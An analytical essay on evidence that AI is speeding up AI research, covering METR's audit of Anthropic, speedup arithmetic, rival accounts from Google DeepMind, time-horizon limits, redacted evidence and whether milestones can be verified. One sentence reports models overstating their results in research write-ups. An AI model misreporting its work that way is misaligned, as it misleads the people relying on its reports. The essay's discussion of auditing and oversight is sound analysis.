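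The main public measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. In the AI Futures Model, each extra point on such an index represents the same proportional increase in effective compute. On that assumption, if a year of progress used to raise effective compute tenfold, it would now raise it about eightyfold.

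METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but thought other factors had probably contributed when progress first sped up in late 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have much more evidence about the pace of improvement than about its cause.

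Even the pace is uncertain, since other ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, it got 1.4. METR said this figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the apparent acceleration is not real.

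The evidence for a lasting acceleration depends heavily on unreleased models. In Anthropic's June data, Claude Mythos Preview looked like a single jump, followed by progress at the usual pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models are still consistent with this reading but argues that the internal models rule it out. Adding the most recent ones raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The estimate could move again, since a few models were enough to change it this much, but a lasting acceleration would be expected to produce a run of models above the old trend, as seen here.

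Anthropic's own figures support the same conclusion, but only weakly, because METR and Anthropic were looking at much of the same data. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of the company's August risk report had a central estimate just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low.

### How a doubled pace became a five-month lead

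On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up overall progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. METR's figures give about the same number. A pace of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal, and 80% of 0.9 is 0.72, which gives 1.72. Using METR's rounder figure of 2, and assuming that the causes multiply instead of adding, gives 2^0.8, or 1.74.

The 1.7 figure is a speedup of all AI progress, including the part that comes from using more chips, so AI must be speeding up the researchers' own work by much more than that. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026).

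If half of progress comes from better software and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, software must improve 2.4 times as fast for total progress to be 1.7 times as fast (half of 2.4 plus half of 1 is 1.7). Software research needs both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, software progress is proportional to the square root of each, so labour must be 2.4² times as productive, or about 6 times. The table shows the same calculation for other values in METR's range, attributing 80% of the acceleration to AI in each case.

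| Pace of progress compared with the past | Overall speedup from AI | Software speedup needed | Labour speedup needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's judgment) | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 1.4 (all developers' models) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 1.9 (Anthropic's models) | 1.7 | 2.4 | 6 |
| 3 (high end of METR's judgment) | 2.6 | 4.2 | 18 |

The labour figures are probably too low, because faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. Cotra estimates that for AI to double the rate of progress, researchers would now need to work perhaps 10 times faster, though the figure could be substantially higher or lower. Cotra compares this to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside.

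If the true pace is 1.4, the required increase in researchers' productivity is less than threefold, which is close to Kokotajlo's August estimate that AI made engineers twice as fast. If the pace is 1.9, either AI's help grew enormously in a few months or the August estimate was much too low. A labour speedup of 6 to 10 times would also put coding uplift close to 20, where Kokotajlo expects an automated coder.

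Lifland and colleagues had considered this very unlikely. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, their August model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress at least 1.7 times by November. In one version of their November forecast, they assume that the speedup was only 1.2 times in May. AI's contribution (the speedup minus 1) would then have grown from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months, doubling about every 3.3 months.

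The five-month lead over AI 2027 is harder to reproduce. The scenario's speedups apply only to algorithms. They are 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 4 in March and 10 in June. By the simple conversion in the table, an overall speedup of 1.7 corresponds to 2.4 for algorithms, which the scenario reaches before the end of 2026, so actual progress would be roughly on schedule. A five-month lead would mean that actual progress matches the scenario's April 2027, when its speedup is between 4 and 10.

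Diminishing returns could explain part of the difference. After a year of unusually fast progress, people working without AI would find further improvements harder than before, so AI must be helping more than a comparison with the historical rate suggests. The lead therefore depends on a good deal of modelling, but the surprise relative to the August forecast doesn't, because there the authors compared the same quantity with their own model.

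The same authors who put the research speedup far behind the scenario in August put it ahead in November, less than three months later. AI may have improved that fast, but they had also switched from their own estimates of uplift to METR's analysis of an index.

The 2027 forecast doesn't depend entirely on AI having caused the recent progress in research taste, since extending that progress at the same rate also gives 2027. The cause still matters because it affects how long progress can continue at that rate.

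### Is AI really the cause?

METR found that faster growth in training compute explained little of the acceleration. The economics blogger Karthik Tadepalli at first endorsed METR's findings but then had doubts. *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) points out that METR did not rule out faster growth in the compute used for experiments. A company has good reason to give its researchers more chips when they become more productive, so Tadepalli expects that Anthropic did. If experiment compute grew at twice its usual rate, overall progress would be 1.24 times as fast even with no extra help from AI, according to a model that Greenblatt published for Redwood Research.

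That is only about a quarter of the acceleration METR found, and METR had already attributed a fifth of the acceleration to other causes. Experimental computing power would have to have grown much faster to be as important as AI, as Tadepalli expects. The growth would also be partly an effect of AI if AI is the reason Anthropic gave its researchers more chips. The objection still matters for the forecast, because a company can't keep moving chips into experiments forever.

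Tadepalli's other main argument is that the implied speedup of researchers is implausibly large. In Greenblatt's model, AI would have to make researchers work seven times faster to speed up overall progress by a factor of about 1.6. If making researchers n times faster is worth as much as having n² times as many, as in the AI Futures Model, this speedup is equivalent to having 49 times as many researchers. Anthropic should then prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI, and Tadepalli doubts that its staff would agree.

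OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's headcount or computing power they would give up to use the latest AI instead of GPT-5.2. The median answers were 40% of headcount or 30% of computing power. Tadepalli calculates that this implies a labour speedup of about 1.3 times, which would make overall progress only 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast.

The 98% figure is a good reason to doubt the higher estimates, even though Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold speedup in informal polls. OpenAI's survey is weaker evidence against them because it compared the latest AI with an older model, GPT-5.2, rather than with no AI, so it leaves out any speedup GPT-5.2 already provided. Tadepalli expects the true speedup to be slightly higher than 1.3.

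Progress can also speed up without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several curves to four measures of capability and tested how well each curve predicted data left out of the fit. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

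Before METR's report, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* suggested that Anthropic's jump with Mythos Preview might be due to a bigger model, since it cost about five times as much to use. Todd found this more plausible than a feedback loop in which AI was already tripling the pace of Anthropic's research. METR has since found that training compute played only a small part, which makes a bigger model a less convincing explanation. Mowshowitz reports that Todd has now extrapolated Anthropic's automation data to Claude leading the company's internal research in mid-2027.

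Tadepalli also argues that METR's findings don't show what happens after AI research is automated. An AI that excels at AI research might still need data from other fields to match their top experts, and collecting that data could be slow. METR's evidence therefore supports the group's date for a superhuman AI researcher more directly than it supports the group's estimate of a 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI before 2028.

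### A different account from Google DeepMind

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported no significant speedup in its AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen steadily. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

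The 88% figure is about coding, and it means AI handled only about one change in eight by itself, which is far from replacing the engineers. It is weaker evidence about uplift, because an engineer who gives an agent a few directions may still finish the job many times faster. The steady index challenges METR's result more directly because, like Anthropic's index, it covers the whole research process. The two companies' indexes may differ in important ways, but if both are sound, Anthropic is getting a benefit from AI that Google DeepMind was not.

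A month later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior Google DeepMind executive, gave a different account in an interview covered by The News International (2026). He called recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains. Both accounts could be true if AI's help grew during the autumn. AI might also have offset the growing difficulty of finding improvements, which would keep the index on its previous trend. For the period it covers, the October report deserves more weight than a general remark in an interview because it includes measurements.

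Google's models were far behind Anthropic's and OpenAI's on public benchmarks six months earlier, but its new ones quickly caught up. Tadepalli sees this as further evidence that better internal models are not the main source of progress, since otherwise the company with the weaker ones should have fallen further behind. But public models are a poor guide to internal ones, and Tadepalli accepts that Google DeepMind's internal models are probably still behind.

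### Can AI do the research as well as the coding?

Company-wide figures mix coding with research judgment, but controlled tests can separate them. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on two research questions from unpublished work. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had done the original work rejected both results. Two questions make a very small sample, but this is the order AI 2027 predicted, with engineering first and research judgment later.

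In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported a test that depends more on judgment. Models had to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently developed and that the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both models also failed to interpret their results correctly, overstating them in their write-ups. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so their scores are weak evidence of whether they could have invented it.

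These failures are compatible with METR's estimate. People at Anthropic can choose the experiments while AI builds and runs them, and in the AI Futures Model, unlimited coding labour alone makes research about 15 times faster. Research can therefore become 1.7 times faster overall without an AI that has good research taste, which a superhuman AI researcher must have. Both tests are stronger evidence against a superhuman AI researcher arriving in 2027 than against an automated coder arriving then.

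There is also evidence that AI's research taste is improving quickly. In August, Halstead cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised his estimate of how fast research taste improves because of the same work. Halstead also took it as a sign that human-level coding was nearer, since he had expected research taste to take longer. AI tends to do best when answers are easy to check, so the result may not carry over to open-ended research. But Epoch AI's task also had a measurable outcome, and the models still fell far short of the human method.

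## Could anyone outside the company tell that the milestone had been reached?

People outside the company probably couldn't tell when it happened. AI Futures Project defines the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher by what a company would do if it had to give up either its AI or its people, and no company has to make that choice. The company would also have the AI before anyone else, perhaps by months. And the tests outsiders use become less reliable as AI gets closer to the milestone.

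### A choice no company has to make

A company that had just built an automated coder would have good reason to keep its engineers. In the earlier example of a 100-day project, dismissing them would lengthen the work from five days to almost 100.

Outsiders can learn very little from how many engineers a company employs. That number could stay level or even rise when the milestone arrives, because each engineer gets so much more done with AI. A company might also dismiss engineers to save money while its AI is still far from replacing them.

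A trial could come much closer to the layoff test without anyone losing a job. Suppose a company picked some projects at random, then gave half to engineers without AI and half to AI without engineers. If the AI did at least as well, the company would have an automated coder. A trial covering 2% of the company's projects would reduce its output by less than 2%.

But each project in the trial would take about 100 days instead of five. At Kokotajlo's doubling time of five months, AI's contribution to engineers' speed would grow by more than half while the company waited for the result. Engineers who had spent a year directing agents might also be out of practice at working without them, which would make the AI look better.

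METR's trials measure uplift, or how much AI helps developers, by comparing their work with and without it. None of the trials tested AI working without people, so they can't show whether it could manage alone. METR has also found that the trials are getting harder to run, because more and more developers refuse to work without AI.

### Counting the code that AI writes

A company can easily measure the share of code changes its AI completes without human help. At Google DeepMind in October 2026, it was about 12%. Even a high share is hard to interpret, because it doesn't show whether the AI could do the remaining work. Suppose AI does 95% of a company's coding by itself. It barely passes the layoff test if it can do the other 5% at a twentieth of the engineers' speed, but fails if it can't do some of that 5% at all.

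A figure close to 100% would be better evidence, but the figure could stay low long after the milestone if the company required an engineer to approve every change for security reasons.

The amount of code is a worse measure. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code as they did before 2026, but adds that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt notes that Anthropic's staff reported working only 20 to 40% faster in 2025, when AI was probably already writing most of the code they committed.

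Even simple counts can lead to disputes. In March 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Greenblatt believes the prediction didn't come true but calls the situation "somewhat complicated".

### Where time horizons run out

METR publishes a model's time horizon only after the model is public, so its chart can't show a milestone that a company has reached in private. METR's current tasks also can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, according to a warning it added to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May 2026. Kokotajlo's threshold for an automated coder was about 2,000 hours, or seven doublings above that limit.

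Longer tasks are expensive for METR to add because it usually finds out how long a task takes by paying skilled people to do it. At $150 an hour, the rate it first paid the developers in its productivity experiment, one attempt at a month-long task would cost about $25,000, and one at a year-long task would cost $300,000. METR would also have to wait a year for its first measurement of the year-long task. If time horizons double every four months, they would grow eightfold in that time.

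METR's update of November 2026 includes much longer tasks but uses estimates of how long people would take to complete them, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. The update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in its full title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

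Errors in the human times affect the horizons more than the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At four months per doubling, that would shift the date when AI crosses a given threshold by almost five months. Relying on estimates for the longest tasks makes such an error more likely.

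A longer task isn't always harder for AI, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared how long 228 tasks took humans with how well 26 AIs did on them. Among tasks that took humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose fairly steadily with length, which supports extending the trend. But the data include few long tasks, and difficulty could level off again among tasks that take months. An AI that reached that level could go from tasks that take weeks to tasks that take years with little improvement in ability.

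Time horizons also depend on the kind of task. METR (2026) found them to be 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks. An engineer's job includes both, so a single horizon doesn't describe the whole job.

METR has begun testing judgment more directly. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are closer than fixing code to the work of a superhuman AI researcher, and the results suggest that the public models aren't close to doing that work. However, when a model produces no useful designs, forecasters have no trend to extend and can't tell whether it is one year from success or ten. The scores also depend on the opinions of METR's staff, who can assess far fewer answers than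 a program can.

### What METR saw and the public did not

The public can't check most of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and METR confirms that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster.

According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions cover key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. The details of bottlenecks would be especially useful because they would show what AI still couldn't do. METR wrote that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal.

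Public models are a poor substitute for the missing evidence because the acceleration is clear only when unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

Publishing all the evidence would not have settled the question. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about how to combine it. People inside the company might therefore also disagree about whether the milestone had been reached.

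One finding left unredacted was that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". This makes it very unlikely that Anthropic had a superhuman AI researcher in October 2026. It is weaker evidence against Anthropic having an automated coder, because a coder doesn't have to choose the experiments.

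Anthropic's August risk report shows what readers can miss without access to the private version. The public version said AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version added that the overall figure plausibly exceeded 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

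METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after that date. In AI 2027, only three months separate the superhuman AI researcher from an AI vastly better than any human researcher. At that pace, an audit as slow as METR's could report the first milestone after the company had passed the second.

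Auditors also depend on the companies they assess. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities partway through METR's work. METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

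In an earlier review, METR (2026) wrote that the evidence in Anthropic's February risk report alone would probably not have convinced it that the risk from automated research was very low. It accepted that conclusion because of evidence that appeared after Claude Opus 4.6 was released, including METR's own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field. Auditors would not have this kind of evidence for a model that nobody outside the company had used.

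Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of audits is premature, because companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could clearly confirm or refute, and there are no settled methods for testing such claims. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but the same applies to the superhuman coder milestone. An auditor can check a company's accounts because accountants agree on what counts as revenue, whereas forecasters don't agree on how good an automated coder has to be.

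### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic has at least written down a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. It appears in the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safety measures Anthropic will take as its models become more capable. As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic crosses the threshold when two things are true:

- Overall progress is, or will soon be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
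- The cause is plausibly AI automating the research, as opposed to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In its IPO filing, Anthropic said it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company already had. The two reached different answers in the same week, although the threshold is a number and they disagreed over only a short period.

Crossing this threshold wouldn't show whether the company had an automated coder. Kokotajlo expects an automated coder at a coding uplift of 20. That would come before the threshold if doubling the pace of progress takes an uplift of about 40, as Anthropic estimated, but well after it if doubling takes only about 5, as Greenblatt thinks.

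The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework set its highest threshold for self-improvement closer to the later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, than to the superhuman coder. A model could cross it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months. The first condition is as hard to observe as the superhuman AI researcher. An observer could measure the second only with access to the company's unreleased models, and only after the faster pace had lasted for months.

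Both companies decide for themselves whether they have crossed their thresholds. A company has a reason to delay declaring that it has crossed one if doing so triggers costly safety measures, and a reason to declare it early if it wants to impress investors. An announcement is therefore most convincing when it goes against the company's interests.

### Judging a prediction by a deadline

Greenblatt faced the same problem with a prediction by Anthropic. In March 2025, the company said it expected "powerful AI", with abilities that match or exceed those of Nobel Prize winners in most fields, to arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. In the Redwood Research essay, written in the autumn of 2025, Greenblatt makes this prediction possible to judge by interpreting powerful AI as an AI that could do virtually all of the work in three areas: AI research, the remote part of research at a typical company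 or laboratory in most other fields, and most remote white-collar jobs.

If AI clearly can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he will count the prediction as false. He thought AI company employees could fairly easily judge whether AI could do all of AI research. The public might find out later if the company kept its best models to itself. At the time, he gave the prediction about a 6% chance.

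To test the prediction before its deadline, Greenblatt worked out what should happen earlier if it was right. He shortened the remaining time in the AI 2027 scenario by 40%. On that schedule, research engineers would be working 1.8 times as fast with AI in March 2026, almost 3 times as fast in June and 5 times as fast in September, and AI would take over research engineering completely in December. His own forecast for that December was a speedup of only about 1.75 times.

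In April 2026, Anthropic's staff poll gave a speedup of 4, which the fast timeline didn't reach until the summer. Greenblatt's own estimate for research engineering was 1.75, slightly below the fast timeline's figure for March. Both numbers suggest that his forecast for December was too cautious, but they don't settle whether progress was a little behind the fast timeline or months ahead of it.

He had also suggested that outsiders could estimate the length of task AI could do inside a company by halving METR's 50% time horizon. In the fast timeline, AI can do a day's work by March 2026 and two weeks' work by June, which correspond to METR horizons of 16 hours and 160 hours. METR's measurements become unreliable at 16 hours, so this check stopped working at the first of these horizons.

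Forecasting sites can settle questions more simply by naming a published result in advance. The Metaculus question on RE-Bench did this, and anyone could look up the best score at the end of 2025. The automated coder has no such score, so a question about it would have to name a judge instead, such as an outside group with access to the leading company. On a fixed date, the group would say whether the company's AI alone could do at least as much coding as its engineers alone. METR was free to publish its highest-level conclusions about Anthropic, so a company might let the group publish a one-word answer even if the company redacted all the reasons.

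### Can the forecast fail?

The forecasts published since August 2026 assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The assumption makes them clearer, because the forecasters no longer have to guess what governments and companies will decide. It also gives the forecasters an excuse if no superhuman AI researcher has arrived by the end of 2027, since they could say that someone slowed progress down.

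Anthropic has already slowed down on purpose. It moved its next pretraining run from November to January (Parekh 2026, in *AI*) and added its 14-day wait. By Lifland's estimates, the training delay adds only two or three days, and both measures together would move the deadline only from the end of 2027 to the middle of January 2028. The longer legal waiting period that Amodei proposes would move it to about the beginning of March.

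These estimates are valuable mainly because Lifland published them before anyone knew the outcome. They may be wrong, since they come from the people whose forecast is in question. But if the milestone were a year late, the forecasters couldn't blame a delay they had estimated at a few days without admitting that their model of AI research was badly wrong.

Other slowdowns are harder to account for. Cotra notes that by September 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their training to improve safety. Judging the forecast would require estimating the delay from each such decision. The November forecast is also conditional on no "substantial" deliberate slowdown, and Lifland and colleagues would have to say how much delay is substantial. A long pause across the whole industry would make the forecast impossible to judge.

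Another possible excuse is that a company reached the milestone without telling anyone. This gets less believable with time, because the milestone should have large effects. In the April 2025 forecast, a superhuman AI researcher speeds up work on algorithms 25-fold. If algorithms account for half of progress, overall progress becomes 13 times as fast, so six months would bring more than six years' worth of progress at the old rate. The easy improvements would run out well before that, but the company's models should still improve dramatically. If every leading company released new models for a year and none was much better than the old trend predicted, either the milestone hadn't arrived or it mattered far less than the forecasters thought.

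A single miss counts against a forecast given as a probability, but doesn't refute it. Suppose one forecaster gives a 75% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 and another gives 45%. If none arrives that year, the first forecaster had given that outcome a 25% chance and the second 55%, so the result favours the second by about two to one. Wide forecasts are harder to test. Lifland's August range for the automated coder extends to 2070, so even an arrival in the 2050s would fall inside it.

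The forecast has already failed once, by predicting progress that was too slow. In November, METR's report implied a speedup that had very little chance under the August model. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged this within a week and began looking for the model's errors. Predictions about a measurable quantity a few months ahead can test the forecast long before anyone can agree on whether the milestone has been reached. For such a test to be independent of the company's choices, auditors would have to repeat the measurement regularly and publish every result.
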